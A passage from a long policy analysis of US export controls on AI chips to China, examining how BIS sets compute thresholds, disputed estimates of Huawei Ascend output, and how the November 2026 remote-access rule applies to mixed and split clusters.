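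The controls alone don't explain the remaining lag, because Chinese companies also have less money. Kyle Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs lack computing power partly because of limited capital, as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Given that gap, Chinese companies would have had fewer chips even without the controls. The two causes are also hard to separate, since a company has less reason to raise money for chips it isn't allowed to buy.

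Other factors reduce the lag that the controls would otherwise cause. Chinese developers can read American research and train on text from American models, so they can stay fairly close with much less computing power. They have also written more efficient software because computing power is scarce.

The comparison is also harder because the models Chinese companies had released by late 2026 came from a period when the companies still had H800s from 2023, H20s from 2024 and Ascends with Korean memory. Patel and colleagues expected the HBM shortage to begin only at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to last into 2026. Models trained in 2027 and later will be the first to depend mainly on what Chinese factories can make, unless imports, smuggling or foreign data centres fill the gap.

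## What BIS's technical assessments can and cannot establish

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets its thresholds under much the same uncertainty, although it can draw on intelligence reports and confidential company records. BIS publishes the thresholds and its general reasons for them, but no calculation showing how it got from those reasons to the thresholds.

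### How BIS arrives at a threshold

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to rely on other agencies when it decides which goods to control. The act names the secretaries of Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and, "as appropriate", the heads of other agencies, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The Energy Department is a useful adviser here because it oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories whose scientists told GAO in 2000 how fast clusters had become.

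The act also exempts BIS from most of the rulemaking procedures that other agencies must follow. BIS can therefore put a rule into force before inviting comments, as it did in 2022 and 2023.

From what the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023, at least five kinds of information go into a threshold:

| Source | What it contributes | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Other departments | military and technical judgement | which departments take part, but not their advice |
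| Intelligence agencies | reports on Chinese buyers and programmes | almost nothing |
| Technical advisory committees | industry engineers' views on formulas and wording | that BIS consulted them, though some sessions are closed |
| Chipmakers | peak speeds, die areas, link speeds | datasheets, but not confidential filings |
| Public comments | objections, questions, possible workarounds | the comments without business secrets, and BIS's replies |

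BIS consulted its advisory committees before the 2022 rule, but says security concerns required it to act quickly. Over the following year it worked with them "extensively" to revise the limits. The committee on information systems helped define TPP. BIS and the committee also considered a practitioner's guide, like the one for adjusted peak performance, but decided a simpler formula would be better. Committee members from industry know chips better than most officials, though some of their employers lose sales when BIS lowers a limit.

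BIS also depends on the company that wants to sell a new chip for much of what it knows about that chip. The chipmaker calculates TPP from its own figure for the chip's peak speed and classifies the chip itself. It can ask BIS to confirm the result, and BIS encourages this for chips that need advance notice, because its staff will already know the chip's characteristics when the notice arrives.

### What the 2023 rule discloses

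The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them under 78 headings. Its replies explain the purpose of each limit, but not why BIS set it at that value. BIS wrote that it wanted to cover chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", but it did not publish an estimate of how useful a chip with a TPP of 4,800 is, how many a large training run needs, or what they would cost a Chinese company.

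The best explanation for the main limits is still Rhodium Group's observation that they lie just below the A100's scores. If BIS chose them for that reason, they reflect a decision to block the A100 and anything better, rather than an estimate of what a cluster can do.

One commenter asked BIS to publish the policy justifications for its chip and computer controls, or at least to show them to the advisory committees. BIS replied that it tries to share the background with the committees, particularly in closed sessions, and added that the law requires it to keep some licensing information confidential. That justifies protecting company secrets, but BIS could still publish a calculation for a hypothetical cluster based on public datasheets.

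BIS understood that the number of chips matters. It asked the public to propose chips that would work normally in small groups but could not join a large cluster, and offered to exempt them from the export limits. In its example, up to 256 accelerators could exchange data freely within one product, but the product could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second. A model with 70 billion parameters produces 140 gigabytes of gradients per training step at 16 bits, so each product would need at least 140 seconds to send them. China Telecom's training steps took 25 to 36 seconds in total. Such a bandwidth cap would seriously hinder ordinary training, but would be less of an obstacle to a method like the one Ant adopted, in which groups of chips combine their results only occasionally.

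BIS also invited information on what China could make for itself, and referred readers to its fifth question. But that question asks how to refine the chip limits and the exemption for chips outside data centres, and none of the seven questions is about Chinese production. Another reference in the rule is also off by one, so BIS may have deleted a question about Chinese production from an earlier draft. The public could still comment on Chinese production, but had no specific question from BIS to answer.

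### What the formula leaves out

At least five things outside TPP and performance density affect how much computing power a developer really has:

| Missing from the formula | Data that would measure it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a whole system | time to train the same model on clusters of several sizes | chipmakers, cloud companies, research laboratories |
| Utilisation | logs from real training runs | the developers |
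| Software | repeated tests on the same chips as programs improve | chipmakers and developers, with some results public |
| Mixing of chips | records of which chips worked on the same job | whoever runs the data centre |
| Chips a buyer already has | records of sales and resales, and counts on site | sellers, distributors and buyers, and in part intelligence agencies |

The speed of a whole system is the easiest of these to measure. At the price Chinese companies paid, 1,000 H20s would have cost about $12 million, and the government could have asked Nvidia to run the tests on its own chips. BIS would have to repeat the tests regularly, because better software can multiply the speed of the same chips, as it did for Guo and colleagues.

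BIS will find it much harder to learn utilisation in China, because Chinese developers have little reason to disclose it. Their published figures imply 35 percent for DeepSeek's H800s and perhaps as little as 9 percent for Meituan's cluster. At 9 percent, 1.8 million H100-equivalents would do about a tenth as much useful work as 4.8 million at 35 percent. Classified information may narrow that range, but nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

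Exporters also do not know how many chips a buyer already has. One commenter warned that a Chinese owner could quietly add other suppliers' parts to a computer until it became a supercomputer under the American rules, and wanted a published list of such installations. BIS replied that it would keep adding the organisations involved to its Entity List of restricted buyers, and that exporters should assess the information that reaches them in normal business. It did not expect them to collect a statement from every computer user in China. This spares exporters a lot of paperwork but leaves them without a running total of each buyer's chips.

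BIS could fill part of this gap itself by using its powers to inspect exporters' records and issue subpoenas. It could probably reconstruct most of Nvidia's legal sales to China, including chips that needed no licence. It could not do the same for Huawei's production or smuggled chips.

Inspections in China could also help. Jeffrey Kessler, who has headed BIS since 2025, told Congress in July 2026 that Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 had to accept inspections. He did not say whether any had taken place, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) by FDD, a Washington research institute that opposes the sales. In a normal inspection, officials check whether the buyer is genuine, whether it received the goods and what happened to them. To learn whether H200s were training a model alongside Huawei's Ascends, an inspector would also need to see the data centre's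 job records.

### The estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips

BIS rarely publishes an estimate that outsiders can check. Kessler gave one at a House hearing on 12 June 2025, saying that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that Kessler also said most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) gives the same number.

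Kessler called the number "our assessment", but published accounts of the hearing do not include an explanation of how BIS reached it. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000, four times as many. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had already produced 507,000 in 2024, before Kessler spoke. Kessler's number can be right only if these partly overlapping estimates are very wrong.

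Kessler may have counted only what Chinese factories could produce, which would leave out chips with Taiwanese dies. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Huawei's flagship chip seemed to have been made in Taiwan and South Korea (Moolenaar 2025). But Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC alone was on course to make enough dies for about 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, so leaving out Taiwanese dies doesn't explain the gap.

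Excluding chips with foreign memory as well would lower the number much further, because Chinese factories made very little high-bandwidth memory. BIS's estimate could then be roughly right as a measure of China's self-sufficiency, but it would still be a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers could get, since an Ascend with Korean memory trains models just as well. Counting dies instead of chips would make the discrepancy larger, because each 910C contains two dies.

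The difference of 600,000 chips is enough for 12 clusters the size of Meituan's. It also affects how BIS should judge its export limits, because they achieve less when China's domestic supply is larger.

A low figure made the controls look successful, but Kessler told the committee to avoid "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. Kessler was asking for a larger budget at the time.

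One doubtful estimate is not enough to judge BIS's unpublished work. The only other forecast in its public record that is easy to check is for licence applications. BIS expected the 2022 controls to bring 1,700 extra applications a year, and acknowledged in 2023 that the actual number was lower.

### Staff, money and companies' self-policing

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS's budget for its main export-control work had hardly changed since 2010, adjusted for inflation. BIS's total budget was $191 million. Licence applications rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023.

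BIS's main computer systems date from 2006. In 2022 its staff told CSIS that they spent about 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analysing it. The subcommittee's staff found the same problems when they examined the systems two years later. A search could miss a company because someone had typed "Inc." instead of "Incorporated", and several analysts sometimes had to run overlapping searches and combine the results in a spreadsheet. A former official told House investigators that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there. With these limitations, BIS would struggle to count China's chips, even from records it already has.

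The subcommittee was mainly investigating how ordinary American chips ended up in Russian weapons, and its Democratic staff wrote the report. The report is therefore better evidence about BIS's enforcement than about the quality of BIS's engineering advice.

The same investigation found that BIS left chip companies to design their own export-control programmes. BIS publishes recommendations but requires no particular safeguard. Between the start of fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, it reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies. BIS argued that voluntary cooperation works better than a single rule because manufacturers and distributors have different businesses.

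How much this matters depends on what the company is reporting. Reporting a false peak speed would be risky, because customers and competitors test new chips themselves. A seller's account of where its chips ended up after passing through two resellers is much harder to check, and an estimate of China's total computing power depends on that information.

BIS's funding has since gone down and then up. The Trump administration cut $20 million in March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). It then requested $303 million for fiscal year 2026, as Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported, which was 77 percent more than BIS had after the cut. The House supported the increase but the Senate agreed to less, according to Huizenga in *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*.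 For 2027 the administration wants $450 million, an increase of $215 million according to the political news service Legis1. That implies a 2026 budget of about $235 million.

Most of the new money would pay for investigators. In the written testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for 370 more enforcement positions and for 38 engineers and other specialists. The specialists would carry out the technical assessments and licensing decisions that enforcement cases depend on. They could presumably also help set thresholds, but Kessler did not give that as a reason for hiring them.

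Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Engineers who test clusters would bring in no fines, so their work is harder to justify this way. BIS also has to compete with chip companies to hire these engineers. At the June 2025 hearing, a congressman described a planned bill that would let BIS hire technologists for a year at competitive pay, and Kessler said it sounded helpful, according to Nimitz Tech's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025). Kessler also acknowledged recent staff losses but said BIS could still do its job.

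### The case for BIS's method

BIS corrected its first attempt in about a year, but in the 1990s dispute the government kept MTOPS for more than five years after GAO called the controls ineffective.

BIS can also use intelligence that it can't publish. A limit that looks arbitrary may rest on good evidence about a particular weapons programme or buyer, and BIS may have considered a question even if it published no answer. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, and BIS can't expect outsiders to put much trust in evidence they can't examine.

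The most practical defence is that exporters must be able to apply the rule. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set two requirements for a warning sign to help chip factories recognise suspicious orders. A factory had to know the relevant facts already or be able to find them easily, and those facts had to strongly indicate that the chip was restricted. BIS chose the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Utilisation would fail the first requirement, because an exporter can't know how well a customer will run its cluster.

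With a precise limit, chipmakers also know exactly how good a chip they may sell. When a congressman raised this in June 2025, Kessler replied that companies will follow lawful guidelines and that BIS must make sure the limits don't unintentionally harm national security, according to Nimitz Tech.

This defence justifies a simple rule, but not a simple assessment behind it. A bridge's weight limit is one number that drivers can easily follow, yet engineers calculate it from the whole structure. BIS could likewise keep TPP as the legal measure and set the threshold by estimating how many chips a buyer could get, how well they would work as a cluster and how much delay the limit would cause. It may already do this in private, but nothing in the 2023 preamble suggests that it does.

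### Errors of knowledge and choices of policy

BIS makes an error of knowledge when better information would have led it to choose a different limit. More engineers could prevent many of these errors. They would not change BIS's policy choices, where it has the information but gives more weight to something else, such as trade or diplomacy.

The 2022 test that let the H800 through seems to have been mostly an error, since BIS tightened it once it understood how well such chips could train models. The exemption for gaming cards was a choice, because BIS knew how fast they were and did not want to restrict a consumer product. The H20 involved both a choice and an error, because BIS deliberately left the memory inside finished chips uncontrolled but probably underestimated how important inference would become.

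BIS's decision to make H200 sales possible was clearly a matter of policy, because BIS knew that the chip's TPP was more than three times the limit of 4,800. The sales followed an agreement between the Trump administration and Nvidia that gives the government 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD. By July 2026 BIS had approved licences worth about $10 billion, although Nvidia had shipped very few of the chips, as Legis1 reported. Kessler said that BIS had screened the buyers for national-security risks and refused some orders, but he did not explain how it screened them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether BIS considers how much computing power a buyer already has.

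BIS may have made a similar choice about chip factories. A Senate Banking Committee letter to Kessler cites a June 2026 Politico report that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for them. In August the House Select Committee on China (2026) also wrote to Kessler about chipmakers' checks on their customers.

Even a perfect estimate of chips' performance would not prevent some export control failures. According to FDD, the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that its suspension of an earlier rule on AI chip exports had let Chinese companies buy high-end components without a licence for more than a year.

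The kind of judgement behind the remote-access rule of November 2026 is harder to determine. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that two other bodies had ordered and drafted the rule: the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, and the Treasury. In the 2023 preamble, BIS had presented the choice of limits as its own. The 2018 act lets BIS rely on agencies other than the ones it names, so the Treasury's involvement is not improper in itself. But the announcement does not indicate whether BIS's engineers worked out the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP or received it from others. The threshold equals exactly 2,500 chips at the old limit, which could be a rounded engineering estimate or a convenient number that several agencies could agree on.

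## Rules that count computing power in total, tested on a mixed cluster

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is the latest of several attempts to limit groups of chips instead of single chips. Some add up the chips in one building, and others add up a country's imports or the computing power that a data centre rents to Chinese customers. Only one proposal, which never became a rule, would have counted all the computing power in China.

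### The supercomputer control of 2022

The October 2022 rule included a limit on total computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send chips or computers to China, even ones below the 3A090 limits, if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of 400 large server racks. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this control when it rewrote the chip limits in 2023.

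The definition describes the whole system, so every chip in the system counts, including old and Chinese-made ones. The Institute for Progress's figure of 2,700 H20s per data centre comes from this limit. An H20 has a peak of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, an Nvidia format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them less precisely, so 2,703 of them reach the limit of 200 petaflops. Spreading the chips out inside a building would hardly help a buyer stay under it, because even one eight-chip server in each of 400 racks adds up to 3,200 chips.

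Like adjusted peak performance, the control fits AI badly because it leaves out arithmetic on the shorter numbers that developers mostly train with. The H20 can perform up to 44 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so if only those counted, the limit would rise to about 4,500 chips. A chip that could handle only 8-bit and 16-bit numbers would add nothing to the total. The exporter also has to know about the supercomputer, and a distributor shipping 500 chips may not know that the buyer owns 3,000 others.

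### National totals and shares of American sales

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set national limits on computing power, partly to keep countries from supplying it to China. China itself stayed under a presumption of denial, and 18 close allies had no national cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* allocated most other countries 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s.

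Data-centre companies could apply to import more. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a "national" status, which would have given each holder its own cumulative TPP allocation, and a "universal" status, which would have let a company build around the world under a single authorisation. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer (about 1,700 H100s), needed no licence and didn't count toward the national total. Thirty buyers using the full exemption could together have imported more in one year than their country's three-year allocation.

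The Diffusion Rule would also have required a licence to export the parameters of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, regardless of how many chips were used. This included models trained abroad on controlled chips. A Chinese company could have rented H100s in Malaysia, but it would have needed a licence to take the largest models it trained there back to China. However, the threshold was about ten times the number of operations used to train LongCat-2.0, and the rule exempted models with openly published parameters.

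BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. But according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration has attached many of the rule's customer checks to individual licences and bilateral deals.

The January 2026 policy on sales to China counts shipments of one product at a time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second according to AMD's datasheet.

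Because the cap is half of a product's American shipments, a million H200s shipped in the United States would let Nvidia send 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so those 500,000 chips would raise the computing power inside China by more than a quarter, by ChinaTalk's count. The cap grows with American purchases, and every new product that qualifies has its own cap. The cap restricts what the manufacturer ships, so a Chinese company can still combine its H200s with as many Ascends as it can get.

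In August 2025 the House Select Committee on China proposed a "rolling technical threshold", which would let American companies sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best ones China makes in quantity. It would also cap China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of America's. This is the only one of these schemes that would limit everything in a mixed cluster.

The total is hard to measure. Epoch AI's shares put China at about 14 percent of the American total, which is over the ceiling. AI Frontiers' ratios imply between 8 and 11 percent, and King's projection implies less than 5. BIS would therefore have to choose an estimate before it knew whether any exports were allowed. Even with a perfect count, the ceiling could not stop Huawei from making chips. BIS could only reduce American exports as Chinese production grew, and once exports reached zero, the ceiling would have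 no further effect.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule works around that position by regulating the hardware. Its licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the limit to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau.

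A data centre can also come under the rule after its chips arrive. If an operator in Norway bought H100s for Norwegian customers and later wants to rent a large number of them to Alibaba, it needs a licence to do so. Morrison Foerster adds that building the chips into a foreign-made system does not remove them from American control, no matter how small a share of the system's value they make up.

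The limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. In chips, the threshold works out as follows:

| Chip | Most that stay within 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200, in racks of 72 | 288 (four racks) |
| Nvidia H100 | 757 |
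| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,000 |
| Nvidia H20, if it counts | 5,067 |
| Nvidia V100, if it counts | 6,000 |

A data centre can hold up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. At 40 percent utilisation, that many could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's in about four months. The limit is low enough to rule out the largest runs at a single site, but a serious model could still be trained there.

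BIS reviews licence applications above the threshold case by case, so the rule's strictness depends on which licences it grants. Companies that already provide this much computing power to Chinese customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Earlier in 2026, BIS had told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

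The licence requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products for shoppers and posts for social-media users. BIS considers them a smaller threat. The exemption could be valuable to a company like ByteDance, since recommending videos is a large part of its business.

The rule also now requires a licence to export any quantity of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be sent on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

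The rule also tightens the presumption for chip factories that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2025. Factories now have fewer ways to overcome it if the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country that faces a licence requirement for advanced chips. Without this change, a Chinese company building a cluster of weaker chips might order a modest design from TSMC in very large numbers. The tighter presumption makes such orders harder to place, but it doesn't limit the total that a factory may produce.

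### Which chips count toward the 12,000,000

The licence requirement applies to chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090 and certain related products. V100s and H20s fall below 3A090, so a data centre can rent out any number of them without a licence under the remote-access rule. An operator with 20,000 H20s and no controlled chips could rent them all to one Chinese company, even though they total 47 million TPP, nearly four times the threshold. The aggregate limit therefore has the same gap as the single-chip limit, because it applies only when some of the chips exceed the single-chip limit.

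It is less clear how the rule applies to a data centre with both controlled and uncontrolled chips. Morrison Foerster and Wiley both apply the 12,000,000 figure to the computing power that the data centre provides, which could include every chip the customer uses. But BIS says it aims to restrict remote access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors" (the US government now writes "super intelligence", or SI, for AI). That suggests counting only controlled chips. This narrower reading seems more likely because it follows the stated purpose, but a cautious operator would count every chip. Morrison Foerster names the method of adding up computing power as a key issue for companies to raise in comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

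Huawei's Ascend 910C is fast enough to fall under 3A090, and the United States claims authority over some foreign-made chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably made the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in violation of American export rules, because their design or production relied on American technology, and that companies using them risked penalties. By BIS's reasoning, an Ascend in Malaysia is a controlled chip and should count toward the total. But a Malaysian operator might not accept this, or report its Ascends to Washington.

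### One cluster in two places

Suppose a Chinese developer can use the following chips, all in one data centre and on one training run:

| Chip | Number | Total TPP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 500 | 7.9 million | 21% |
| V100 | 3,000 | 6.0 million | 16% |
| Ascend 910C | 2,000 | about 24 million | 63% |
| All | 5,500 | about 37.9 million | 100% |

If the developer reached 20 percent of the cluster's combined peak, a run the size of V3's would take about 81 days. The H100s alone, at 40 percent of their peak, would take more than six months. Combining the chips would therefore be well worth the effort if the engineers could do it.

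Suppose first that the data centre is in Malaysia and that its Malaysian owner bought the H100s before the November rule. The H100s come to 7.9 million TPP, a third below the threshold. If BIS also counts the V100s, the total is 13.9 million and the owner needs a licence. If it counts the H100s and Ascends but not the V100s, the total is 31.9 million, far above the threshold. The same customer using the same machines could therefore be under or over the limit, depending on whether BIS interprets the threshold as covering the V100s and the Ascends.

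A careful owner could avoid the problem by moving the V100s and Ascends into a separate building and renting them to someone else. The owner would then have room for another 257 H100s in the first building, but buying them would now require a licence because the data centre is in Malaysia.

If the same cluster were in China, its H100s would have needed an export licence, and any without one would have been smuggled. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS could approve 500 H100s, since they are below the policy's two per-chip limits and the number would be tiny compared with American sales. The V100s would have needed no licence under 3A090, and the Ascends would never have left China.

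The supercomputer control is the only rule in force that would count all 5,500 chips in China. In TF32, the H100s alone reach about 247 petaflops, which exceeds the limit of 200. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100s and V100s together reach only about 81 petaflops, so whether the cluster exceeds the limit depends on the Ascends. If the cluster qualifies as a supercomputer, an exporter who knows about it needs a licence even for the V100s.

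| Rule or proposal | Cluster in Malaysia | Cluster in China |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer control (2022) | does not apply | counts all 5,500 chips |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, rescinded) | 500 H100s, within the small-order exemption | presumption of denial for the H100s |
| Rolling threshold (proposed 2025) | depends on whether rented chips count | counts all 5,500 chips |
| H200 policy (January 2026) | does not apply | counts only the 500 H100s |
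| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | counts the H100s, possibly the others | adds little to the existing licence requirement |

The November rule has the most effect on Chinese developers that depend on rented Nvidia chips, and almost none on a cluster in China made up mainly of Ascend chips. By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips provided more than a third of China's computing power in April 2026, so the rule could still reduce that total substantially. It would also give Chinese companies another reason to build mixed clusters at home.

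### Splitting the cluster

A customer who wants 10,000 H100s could try to rent 757 or fewer at each of 14 sites. The definition of linked data centres should prevent this for a single training run, because the sites would have to share the work and keep copies of the same model, which is close to what "linked" means.

But each site might belong to a different company, which would see a customer with 700 chips and some traffic to other addresses, and might have no reason to suspect a larger cluster. If the sites exchanged their results only occasionally, as in the training method Ant adopted, the traffic would look unremarkable too. Sending a model with 70 billion parameters at 1 gigabyte per second would take 140 seconds, so sites that did this every four hours would lose about 1 percent of their time. However, training this way may need more data to reach the same quality.

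Splitting is easier still when the jobs are independent. Sites don't need to communicate to answer users' questions, write synthetic training data or test small designs. Fourteen unlinked sites can do this work as well as one large one, and the rule seems to allow it.

Several Chinese customers might also share one data centre, and BIS's wording leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Its summary of the rule refers to computing power for "companies" from the listed countries, while its explanation of the licence requirement refers to "an entity". If the limit applies to each entity separately, ten unrelated customers could rent 700 H100s each in the same building. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's, which makes sense mainly if the Chinese customers' computing power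 is counted together.

Requiring operators to report their large customers to BIS would be a partial remedy, because BIS could then add up what each customer rents at different sites. The monthly reports from American companies come closest to this, but they are a condition for exports to five countries and don't provide a general register of who uses the chips.

A simpler route, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is for a Chinese company to build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The November rule still allows this because it controls exports and transfers in foreign countries, not chips that stay in America. The article also lists pending legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access.

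### Hidden owners and ordinary customers

The headquarters test depends on knowing who the customer is. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Reselling that capacity through another company or two would make the final user harder to identify. A Chinese start-up could also move its headquarters to Singapore and leave most of its engineers in Beijing.

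BIS tried to anticipate some of this. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, and requires data centres, factories and exporters to investigate indirect ownership. Under American export law, "knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking. This should deter large companies that need a steady supply of Nvidia chips, but it will do less to deter a small company set up for one deal, like the shell companies through which Huawei bought from TSMC.

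The rule has already disrupted trade well beyond those cases. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly can't fill existing orders from the region, and banks have paused lending for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites the same research firm's figure of $12.58 billion for cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

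Some of the disruption probably reflects the first weeks of uncertainty and will shrink if BIS grants licences quickly. Some of the halted servers may also have been on their way to China. But a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for its first H100, while an American competitor nearby only has to file reports. This burdens ordinary business and gives countries in the region a reason to buy Chinese chips when those become available.

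The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP burdens small customers less. That much computing power costs about $12 million in chips at the B300's price per unit of speed, so a university or a small company in China can keep renting what it needs. The recommender exemption spares another large group, but it is hard to enforce because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator would need a licence to train the model, but nobody outside the data centre would notice if the operator did not apply for one.

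Operators also face some legal uncertainty about earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about those rentals "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 positions could reasonably object to BIS now treating its old contracts as doubtful.

### What inspections and location checks would add

All the national totals depend on knowing what is already in China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of server and cooling power, that would be enough to run over a million H100s, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 for the end of 2025.

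Part of the evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Such mismatches are normal, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it goes next, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too high for ordinary ones. The records are good evidence of large-scale diversion, though they can't be used to work out how many chips any one developer has.

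Location reporting could help with smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring it for controlled chips. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a signed message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

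A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can't speed up the response, so they can't make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia unless someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign messages.

In the hypothetical cluster, this would expose the 500 H100s if they were in China. It would not help with the V100s, which are too old to have the necessary security features, or with the Ascends, whose maker has no reason to cooperate. If the H100s were in Malaysia, they would report their location correctly even while a developer in Beijing used them remotely. Identifying who rents the chips requires customer information, which the chips don't have.

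An inspector in the Malaysian data centre could get it from contracts, payment records and the software that assigns jobs to chips. Washington has some leverage over host countries that refuse inspections, because under the rule countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

In China, an inspector would normally see only the chips covered by the licence. If the developer had bought 500 licensed H200s instead of smuggled H100s, BIS could ask to visit them, but the V100s and Ascends might be in the next hall, connected by cable. Satellite images would be of little use because the cluster's chips would draw only a little over 4 megawatts, about a fortieth of what the computing equipment at Huawei's Horinger site uses. BIS could make access to job records for the whole site a condition of the licence and refuse further sales if the owner did not comply,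 but this would work only as long as the owner wanted more American chips.
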